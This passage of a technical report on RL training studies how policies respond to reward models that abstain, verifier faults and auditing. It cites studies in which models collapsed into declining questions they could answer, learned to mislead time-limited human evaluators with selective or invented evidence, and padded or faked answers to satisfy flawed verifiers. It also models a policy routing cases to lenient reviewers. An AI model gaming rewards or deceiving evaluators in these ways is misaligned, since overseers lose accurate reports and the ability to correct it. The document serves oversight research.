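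In ordinary training, policies produce responses on which the reward model abstains. In the deferral experiments with DeepSeek-R1, at one threshold, the preference model abstained on 9% of the pairs sampled from the policy. But training can't reinforce a response that never appears, and a response with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only about once in 1,250 groups of eight. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice medical questions, one small model never answered "I don't know" when that earned −0.5 and always did when it earned 0.3. On open-ended questions, training on such rewards failed to reduce wrong answers, which the researchers attribute mainly to the starting model saying "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

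How much a policy can affect abstention depends on why the reward model is uncertain. If people disagree about a political question however the policy answers it, the reward model may abstain on every response. All the responses then earn the same fallback reward, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The policy has more influence when the uncertainty comes from unfamiliar responses, because it can write medical advice as ordinary paragraphs or as a dialogue unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

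Training compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so a fixed fallback reward can teach the policy to seek abstention on some prompts and avoid it on others. Suppose the fallback is 0.5. If scored responses receive 0.2 on hard proofs and 0.8 on casual questions, the policy gains 0.3 by triggering abstention on the proofs and loses 0.3 by triggering it on the questions. A high fallback also raises the group average, which weakens the signal from good responses that the reward model does score. *TIAR* reports a small example with a policy that could decline. When its sliding reward for declining was included in the group average, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with a fixed reward of zero, although this was a single training run.

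### How large the effect could be

The size of the effect follows from the rule applied earlier to invented citations, under which the best policy with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a better-paid type of response by exp(advantage/β). Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the same optimum as a baseline for studying errors in rewards. If s is the share of responses in the abstention region under the reference policy, and d the extra reward that region pays, then

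new odds of abstention = s / (1 − s) × exp(d/β)

A share of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. With β = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the odds grow by a factor of e³ (about 20) to 1.06, a share of 51%. If the reward in the region is 0.3 lower than elsewhere, the odds shrink by the same factor and the share falls to 0.3%.

| Extra reward for abstention | Share, starting from 5% | Share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
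| −0.3 | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| −0.1 | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| +0.1 | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| +0.3 | 51.4% | 2.0% |
| +0.5 | 88.7% | 12.9% |

As with the invented citations, the KL penalty does little to prevent the shift. Moving from 5% to 51% costs only 0.087 in reward.

The calculation assumes that all scored responses to a prompt earn the same. When they differ, the fallback has to compete with the best of them, because training moves the policy towards those. Suppose half the scored responses earn 0 and half earn 1. A fallback of 0.5 equals their average, but under the formula the scored responses together compete as if they all earned

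β log E[exp(r/β)] = 0.93

and the abstention region shrinks from 5% to 0.07%. A policy that can improve will therefore outgrow a fixed fallback. Seeking abstention is more likely on prompts where the policy has little prospect of a good score.

### A game in which abstention pays nothing

Researchers study a similar incentive in strategic classification, where people alter what a classifier sees to get a favourable decision. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds abstention to this setting. For example, a company that screens job applicants automatically might first announce which applications the screen will accept, reject or abstain on. Each applicant then decides how far to exaggerate. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant, while rejection and abstention are both worth 0. Exaggerating by a distance d reduces the applicant's payoff by γd², so no one will exaggerate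 by more than K = 1/√γ.

In the one-dimensional case, applicants' true qualifications are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Let K = 1. A screen that never abstains accepts everyone who appears to be at 0 or above. Every applicant between −1 and 0 exaggerates up to 0, so the company wrongly accepts a quarter of all applicants.

If the screen instead abstains whenever the apparent qualification lies between −1 and 1, it accepts only applicants who appear to be at 1 or above. An unqualified applicant would have to exaggerate by more than 1 to get in, and acceptance isn't worth that much exaggeration, so none of them exaggerates. Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 do exaggerate, and the screen correctly accepts them. It abstains on the quarter of applicants between −1 and 0. If an abstention counts as 0.2 of an error, the company's expected loss per applicant falls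 from 0.25 to 0.05.

Deterrence weakens as exaggeration gets easier. At K = 3, with the same abstention cost, the company's best policy is to accept only applicants who appear to be at 2. The share of all applicants who are unqualified and exaggerate falls from 50% to 25%, but each of them exaggerates by much more, and the total amount of exaggeration rises by a quarter. Once K exceeds 4, every applicant can exaggerate enough to reach any threshold, so abstention deters nobody.

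The result depends on abstention being worth no more to the applicant than rejection. Suppose instead that abstention sends the applicant to a lenient reviewer who approves half of all cases, so that it is worth 0.5, with K = 1 and the abstention band unchanged. An applicant at −1.5, who had no reason to exaggerate before, now gains 0.5 by moving up to −1, minus a penalty of 0.25 for exaggerating. Everyone between −1.71 and −1 also moves up to −1. The abstention rate doubles from 25% to 50%, and the reviewer wrongly approves 21% of all applicants, almost as many as the screen accepted by mistake when it never abstained.

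Leniency thus overturns the conclusion that abstention deters unqualified applicants. The option to abstain still can't hurt a company that chooses its band optimally, since it can always choose not to abstain. The company could also keep some of the deterrent by abstaining only on applicants who appear to be between 0 and 1 and rejecting everyone below 0. Unqualified applicants would then exaggerate up to 0, and the reviewer would wrongly approve about 9% of all applicants. The equivalent for a reward model is to use the fallback reward only where it is lower than the model's provisional score.

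Alkarmi and colleagues assume that applicants can change only how they appear, but training can also make a policy's responses better.

### Policies that can take a safe option

No published experiment appears to have tracked a reward model's abstention rate while a policy trained against it. The deferral experiments with DeepSeek-R1 came close, but they recorded only the total number of judge calls in each run. The nearest evidence comes from policies that can themselves take a safe option for a fixed reward, usually by answering "I don't know".

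In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in the reward for abstaining can change what a policy learns. They trained a small network to move through a maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 50 steps and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. It could also go to a safe square that was much easier to reach. When the reward for the safe square was 0.1, the network stopped going there. At 0.2, it still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it went to the safe square every time.

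Once the network always took the safe option, training could hardly change it. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on other outcomes, and a policy that never attempts the goal generates no evidence that reaching it gives more reward. Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of not making an error. The gradient of this sum stays strong even when the policy almost always takes the safe option.

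For questions with checkable answers, Chow's rule again gives the point at which declining becomes the better choice. With TruthRL's rewards, but −λ instead of −1 for a wrong answer, a policy that is right with probability p does better by answering as long as

λ < p / (1 − p)

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this on school mathematics in *Honesty Is a Race*. The 1.5-billion-parameter model they used was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at a penalty of 2.34. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up declining almost every question. In a run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering even though the penalty was above the threshold.

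Bottman and Oblomkov explain the surviving run as a race between rising accuracy and a falling answer rate. The policy answers less often while declining earns more reward, but at a penalty of 3 it needs to reach only 75% accuracy for answering to earn more again. They tested this explanation on a logic task by comparing ordinary training with a control that gave the same average reward at random, so better answers earned nothing extra. Below the threshold for survival, five of nine ordinary runs survived and two were undecided, while all nine control runs collapsed. A fallback reward that is slightly too high may therefore do no lasting harm if the policy is improving quickly.

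### How one option can spread to every prompt

Che, Yuan and colleagues reported the most severe collapse into abstention in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty high enough that answering everything lost reward on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

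The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 100%. Declining was the right choice on the hard questions, but the same parameters control the choice on every question, so the policy learned to decline easy ones too.

The KL penalty did not make the policy start answering again. If the policy answers with probability p, the gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p). That factor falls from 0.25 when the policy answers half the time to 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, so both gradients shrink. The penalty for declining everything is also small. It is β × ln(1/0.12), or 0.02 at β = 0.01, for a model that starts by answering every question with 88% probability. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after about 6,000 updates,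 and some questions stayed unanswered.

Small rewards can also have large effects because of how GRPO scales them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, varying the reward for declining between −0.5 and 0.5 made little difference. But when declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped abruptly.

Expected reward doesn't explain so sharp a drop, because at −0.9 declining is the better choice only when the chance of a correct answer is below 5%. A likelier cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of five responses are wrong and earn −1, and the fifth declines and earns −0.9, the fifth has an advantage of 2 after scaling, the same as if declining earned 0. Che and colleagues prove that a single response whose reward differs from n − 1 equal rewards gets an advantage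 of ±√(n − 1), whatever the size of the difference. A response given a fallback reward slightly above a group of equal scores would get the same boost.

### Claims that nobody can check

Another experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov is closer to a reward model that abstains. The policy reads a short Python function and either calls it correct, or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. A program can confirm that the function fails on that input. A claim that the function is correct isn't checked during scoring and earns a fixed amount whether or not it is true, which is in effect a fallback reward for an unscored response.

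The fixed reward for an unchecked claim that a function was correct could be too high or too low. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, the reward for a valid failing input was at first about 1.3 times the fixed reward, and the model learned to call almost every buggy function correct. At 2.7 times, it learned to report bugs and still recognised 79% of correct functions, compared with 80% before training. At 4.1 times, the fixed reward was so low that the model learned to avoid the unchecked claim even when it was true, and it called only 45% of correct functions correct. Each result comes from one run, although a second model behaved similarly.

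The policy can keep the relevant knowledge even when its answers change. On the logic task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before training. After honest answers had collapsed, the same classifier still separated true cases from false ones well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

These findings apply best to a reward model with a fixed fallback reward. In both cases, training favors the fixed reward when it is higher than the expected reward from being scored. If the developer drops unscored responses or gives them the group average, abstention brings no fixed reward. "I don't know" is also unusually easy to learn, because one short phrase works on every prompt. The responses that make a reward model abstain may have little in common, and the policy would have to find them separately. A style that causes abstention on every topic would be most like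 "I don't know" and could spread as quickly.

### When reviewers are easier to please

If people judge the cases where the reward model abstains, the reward depends on what they approve. A policy then gains by triggering abstention when reviewers approve responses that the reward model would score low. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that ordinary training can make a policy better at misleading reviewers.

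They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from reward models fitted to human judgements. The programming model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people wrote themselves. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training. The table gives the change in how often they approved the output, their overall error rate, and how often they approved wrong output.

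| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The policy learned to satisfy a proxy for human judgement, and the same behaviour then misled human evaluators who had taken no part in training.

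Suppose reviewers' approval gives a reward of 1 and disapproval 0, and the reward model would score a certain kind of wrong answer at 0.3. If reviewers approve 41% of such answers, abstention yields 0.11 more reward on average than a score would. With β = 0.1, the abstention region then grows from 5% to 14% of responses of this kind. If reviewers approve 65%, the difference is 0.35 and the region grows to 64%. Training that makes the policy more persuasive would therefore also increase its incentive to have its answers sent to reviewers.

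Several things limit this effect in practice. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators little time, so reviewers with more time or better evidence might approve fewer wrong answers. Their models are also old and small, though there is no obvious reason a more capable policy would be less persuasive. Human labels usually arrive after the policy has been updated on the response, so leniency would act mainly through later versions of the reward model. A fast LLM judge gives the policy a more direct incentive, and the earlier examples of policies that learned to deceive stronger judges suggest that a policy could respond to it.

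### Moving to confident errors

When the reward for abstention is low, the policy produces fewer unscored responses, but the remaining scores may still be inaccurate. Suppose that under the reference policy the reward model correctly scores 90% of responses at 0.5, abstains on 8%, and mistakenly gives the other 2% a score of 0.8. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives the following shares.

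| | Reference policy | Fallback 0.2 | Fallback 0.5 | Fallback 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 90% | 68.9% | 65.1% | 30.9% |
| Scored too high | 2% | 30.8% | 29.1% | 13.8% |
| Abstained | 8% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 55.2% |
| Share of scored responses that are scored too high | 2.2% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

With the low fallback, the abstention rate falls from 8% to 0.3%, while the share of scored responses with an inflated score grows fourteenfold. The fallback doesn't cause this growth. At the optimum, the odds between any two responses depend only on their own rewards and reference probabilities, so changing the fallback reward doesn't change the relative proportions of scored responses. A developer therefore can't reduce confident errors by adjusting the fallback, and a falling abstention rate is not evidence that they have become rarer.

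Real training can depart from this result because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues measured the difference on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, this share fell to 2.5% after training, because training on the other problems penalized that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, although the runs varied widely and the median was 11%. With separate parameters for each problem, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

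This suggests that a reward model's most general mistakes are the most dangerous. If it overrates invented citations only in legal questions, training on other topics may discourage them, but if it overrates them everywhere, training on every topic encourages them. A policy could also avoid abstention with a small edit, such as putting the same invented citation in a format familiar to the reward model.

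### Signs an overseer could watch

The overall abstention rate can barely change even when the rates on different prompts move a lot in opposite directions. Suppose that before training, the reward model abstains on 5% of responses to every type of prompt. During training, responses that trigger abstention receive 0.3 more reward than other responses on a tenth of the prompts, and 0.3 less on the rest. With β = 0.1, the abstention rate rises to 51% on the first group and falls to 0.3% on the second, but the overall rate only rises from 5.0% to 5.4%.

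Developers should therefore record the abstention rate separately for each type of prompt at every update, since some of the collapses above took ten updates or fewer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does something similar for a policy that can decline, plotting how often it declines unanswerable questions at each training step, next to its accuracy on answerable ones. For a reward model, the rate is most informative when the set of prompts and the threshold stay fixed, because changing either would also change the rate.

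The abstention rate can rise even if the policy isn't seeking abstention. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the reward model's training data, so a reward model that abstains on novel responses will do so more often. A preference model that abstains on small reward gaps will also abstain more often if the policy's samples become more alike. As a rough check, the formula implies that a rise from 5% to 20%, which multiplies the odds of abstention by 4.75, corresponds to an extra reward of 0.16 at β = 0.1. If the training logs show that unscored responses received no such extra reward, something else probably caused the rise.

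Average reward may rise while the policy collapses, so it can't serve as a warning. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, it rose from below zero towards zero as the model stopped answering. Reviewers' approval can also mislead. If approval of abstained cases rises, a few reviewers should recheck a sample of them without a time limit. A widening gap between the original verdicts and the rechecked ones would suggest that the policy has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

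When the abstention rate falls, the developer also needs to audit the responses that the reward model did score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot tell from training records alone which accepted responses are wrong.

The most direct test is to change the fallback reward. A developer can copy the policy partway through training and continue training both copies with the same prompts and the same frozen reward model, but give one a fallback reward 0.1 higher. Drift and loss of variety should affect both copies about equally. If abstention becomes more common in the copy with the higher fallback reward, and the result holds across different random seeds, the policy is responding to the fallback reward.

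## Errors the reward model makes without abstaining

A confident error triggers none of the signals that make a reward model abstain, so training uses the score and no reviewer sees the case. Suppose a reward model abstains on 9% of comparisons and reviewers label all of them correctly. Their labels give the error rate on that 9%, but the selective risk, which is the error rate on the other 91%, remains unknown. A stricter threshold would make the model abstain on its less confident comparisons first, so it would withhold the confident errors last.

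### Why optimisation collects overrated responses

If the reward model underrates a good type of response, the policy produces that type less often, so the error gradually disappears from training. The error spreads when the model overrates a bad type, as with the invented citations, because the policy then produces more of it. A reward model that fits the observed preferences well is therefore not guaranteed to stay accurate once a policy optimises its scores, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of RLHF.

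Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums with long decimals by building faults into a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the policy dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, and the policy stopped improving. The worst fault was to accept any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

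The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier at first accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused accuracy to collapse. A verifier that accepted them on both sides made more errors, but it only stopped the policy from improving.

Random errors do much less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and reversed all the test results for a random share of its groups of responses. The average score stayed within about one point of error-free training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. Reversing a group's results reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability p, the average update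 is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, before any clipping. At 20%, the average update keeps the correct direction and 60% of its size. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they note that this does not model persistent blind spots. A reward model with fixed parameters makes persistent errors, because it gives the same response the same wrong score every time.

### Errors that grew during training

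Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such errors grow when an LLM judge supplies the reward. The judge checked each response against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for that prompt. They trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies judged the same responses but did not influence training. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

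| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel rejected most of what that judge newly counted as satisfied. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, this policy's medical score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, errors still occurred but did not grow. Each configuration had only one training run, but the weak judge's errors grew by a similar amount with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

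The panel consists of language models, so it can be wrong too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with an exact answer. Their 4-billion-parameter policy explained why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role or the tool requested. A program can check all 124,416 combinations of features, so it can compute exactly which features each decision depends on. They trained the policy against this exact verifier and against seven deliberately degraded ones, and used the exact verifier to give every response a true score. The true score was 0.73 before training. The table gives results for one run with each verifier.

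| Verifier used in training | Its own score at the end of training | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice for the decision | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.96 | 0.84 |
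| Uses an outdated rule | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Four verifiers ended up giving perfect scores to the policies they trained, but the policies' true scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. The verifier that checked only for sufficient features did slightly more damage than the one that misread features at random. A developer would have noticed the random errors because the reported score was low, but the sufficiency check gave a perfect score. Its policy had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision.

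The researchers could predict much of this without training anything. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The sufficiency check did so 21% of the time and tended to score explanations too high. In the original experiments, at the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated them. When the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software and models, the policy did worse than with the exact verifier in all ten runs, so the direction of the effect is well supported. The size of the effect is not well supported, because the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of about 0.22.

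### Two truths with the same training record

In both studies, the researchers found the errors by using a better judge than the one used in training. Moya and colleagues prove that finding such errors requires some outside source. They assume a fixed verifier that answers yes or no and never rejects a correct response, so its only mistakes are accepting wrong responses. The training record can contain every prompt, response, reward, gradient and parameter, but no other information about which responses are correct.

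Suppose a medical verifier accepts answers recommending 5 mg of a drug and answers recommending 50 mg. In one possible world only the 5 mg answers are correct, and in another only the 50 mg answers are. If training starts in both worlds with the same policy and the same random numbers, the policy produces the same first response, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. Every later step is identical for the same reason, so both worlds produce exactly the same training record.

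Any program that reads the record must reach the same conclusion in both worlds. If it identifies the 50 mg answers as errors, it is right in only one of them. It can't even establish that errors exist, because a third world in which both doses are acceptable produces the same record. It also can't guarantee a safe correction, because an update that makes the 50 mg answers rarer without reducing the 5 mg answers removes errors in the first world but correct answers in the second. The KL penalty has the same limitation.

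The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible truth, but a monitor can still work on a particular task. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that did by having the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measuring how much less probable those responses were without it. In every run, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The method needs no panel, but a developer can't know from the training record whether it will work on a new task.

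### How audits break the tie

Moya and colleagues use audit findings, such as the finding that the 50 mg dose is wrong, to correct training. They estimate which change to the policy's parameters would make the errors found in audits more likely, then move the parameters in the opposite direction. They also remove the part of this update that would change how often the verifier accepts a response, so that the probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

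In a test of the method, a small language model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. At the start, the verifier accepted 69.5% of responses, and 30.5% were correct.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
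|---|---|---|
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Audits of a random quarter of accepted responses | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 audits per run on average. At the same audit rate, a simpler correction that ignored its effect on acceptance improved more slowly at first but ended at 96.1% correct.

These conditions were unusually favourable. The audit labels were always right, one trick produced most of the reward for wrong answers, and more than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. If 3% of accepted responses had been wrong, 72 audits would have found about two errors, too few to steer training reliably. When errors are that rare, audits are more useful for measuring them than for steering training.

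### From verifiers to reward models that abstain

The two-worlds argument also applies to a reward model with a reject option. Whether it abstains depends on the response and the model's parameters, which are the same in both worlds. Human labels don't help distinguish the worlds if they cover only abstained cases. The truth about every abstained response can be the same in both worlds while the truth about the scored ones differs, and reviewers would then return the same labels in both. The argument still holds if the model gives a numerical score instead of a yes or no, since the score is also the same in both worlds. Real reward models also underrate some good responses. Moya and colleagues exclude such errors but note that allowing for them only adds more possible truths.

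Their guarantee about corrections is harder to apply to reward models. It assumes that the accepted responses include all the correct ones, so that fewer accepted errors at the same acceptance rate must mean more correct responses. If a reward model gives low scores to some good responses, correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer. With a preference model, a single auditor's disagreement with a verdict also doesn't establish an error, because that auditor may be in the minority. Audits of preferences therefore need to use a panel's majority judgment or count only errors that someone can check, such as a wrong dose or an invented citation.

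In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a system that learns the right answer only when it abstains, as a reward model does if people review only abstained cases. They have the system abstain at random on some cases it could have decided. They start with a set of candidate rules and discard any rule that a revealed answer proves wrong. If each mistake has a 1% chance of being revealed, a faulty rule makes about 100 mistakes on average before it is discarded, and it has a 5% chance of making 300 without detection. More frequent random abstention catches faults sooner but requires more labels. Over T cases, the best balance keeps both the mistakes and the unnecessary abstentions to roughly √T.

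Random audits expose errors in the same way, but training can use the score immediately while a reviewer checks the response.

### Dividing the reviewers' time

The developer can first decide how precisely to measure the error rate on scored cases, reserve enough audits for that, and give the remaining time to abstained cases. If the true error rate is e and reviewers audit n randomly chosen cases, the standard error of the estimate is

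√(e(1 − e) / n)

| Random audits | Errors expected at a 3% rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.7 points |
| 250 | 7.5 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.54 points |
| 4,000 | 120 | 0.27 points |

With 1,000 audits, the standard error is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%. If the developer investigates whenever the audits find 40 or more errors, there is about a 4% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 3%, and about a 94% chance of catching a rise to 5%. The comparison is less certain if the 3% figure also comes from only 1,000 audits. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of 0.87 points, and at a similar false-alarm rate the developer would detect the rise about three times in four.

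The precision depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of scored cases. The team of 40 reviewers described earlier could provide about 3,550 ratings a day, so 1,000 audits would take 28% of its time whether the reward model scored 150,000 comparisons that day or ten million. The other 2,550 ratings could go to abstained cases, which, unlike the audits needed for a given precision, increase as training produces more comparisons.

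Audits should continue throughout training, because an error can spread within 50 steps, as in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The developer could divide the 1,000 audits into batches of 20 at each of 50 checkpoints. A batch would contain four or more errors 0.3% of the time at a 3% error rate, and almost always at a 50% error rate. The developer can therefore detect a collapse from a single batch and a slow rise in the error rate from the combined total.

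If 1,000 audits find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.3 could raise a type of response from 0.3% to almost 6% of the policy's responses. Auditors should also record what kind of error they find, because faults with the same error rate can have very different effects on the policy.

### Why selection probabilities must be known

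Auditing suspicious-looking cases more heavily finds more errors, but it inflates the raw error rate. Suppose a tenth of the reward model's verdicts only just pass the confidence threshold, and 12% of these are wrong. Of the rest, 2% are wrong, so the overall error rate is 3%. If reviewers audit 500 verdicts from each group, they will find about 60 errors in the first and 10 in the second. This gives a raw error rate of 7%, more than twice the true rate.

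The developer can correct this by weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1 / N) × sum over errors found of (1 / probability of auditing that case)

where N is the number of scored cases. Each error in the first group stands for 15,200/500, or 30.4, comparisons, and each one in the second for 273.6. The total is 60 × 30.4 + 10 × 273.6 = 4,560 errors, or 3% of 152,000. If reviewers choose cases by instinct, nobody knows the probabilities and the correction is impossible. If they always skip a type of response, such as very long ones, no weight can make up for the errors they never had a chance to find.

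*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this weighting to direct people to the cases a model is least sure about without biasing the estimate. But the estimate can become very noisy if the model is confidently wrong. An error with a one in 10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 errors if an audit finds it, and as none otherwise. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) found this problem in data from a survey of presidential approval. With a poorly trained model, choosing respondents by uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. The paper proposes mixing the two methods in proportions that depend on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

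In the example above, auditing 500 comparisons from each group gives a standard error of 0.58 points, slightly worse than the 0.54 from purely random selection. The best split, about 205 and 795, gives 0.50. So directing audits towards uncertain cases gains little precision here, and it leaves fewer audits for the confident verdicts, which abstention never sends to a reviewer.

### Errors the auditors also miss

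Auditors can miss real errors and can also object to correct verdicts. If they object to 3% of correct verdicts, the measured error rate rises from 3% to about 6%. A second reviewer can catch most of these false alarms by rechecking only the 60 or so reported errors.

Errors that auditors overlook are harder to correct, because the audit records them as correct verdicts. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models reviewers who accept an AI's answer unless they notice a mistake. If a share e of the answers is wrong and reviewers notice a share q of the mistakes, the audit reports an error rate of e × q. Suppose the true rate is 3% and reviewers notice 80% of errors, so the audit reports 2.4%. If the policy then becomes more persuasive and the true rate doubles to 6% while reviewers notice only 40% of errors, the audit still reports 2.4%.

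One remedy in the paper is to plant sentinel tasks, in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, dividing the reported 2.4% by 0.4 gives the true rate of 6%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the policy's own errors, so developers should base them on confirmed errors from the current policy. Developers cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has yet recognised.

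Auditors are especially likely to share the reward model's blind spots if they apply the same criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original responses on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things a response should include, so even applying it perfectly would have missed much of the decline.

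Auditors should therefore judge whether a response is good without seeing the reward model's criteria. Using several AI auditors from different companies may help less than it seems to. The weak and strong judges in that study made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, such as crediting a response that met only half of a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that their panel shared some of these errors. If every auditor would approve the 50 mg dose, the two worlds still produce the same record, including the audit results. Finding that error requires evidence that doesn't depend on the auditors' judgement, such as a pharmacist's reference or clinical trial results.
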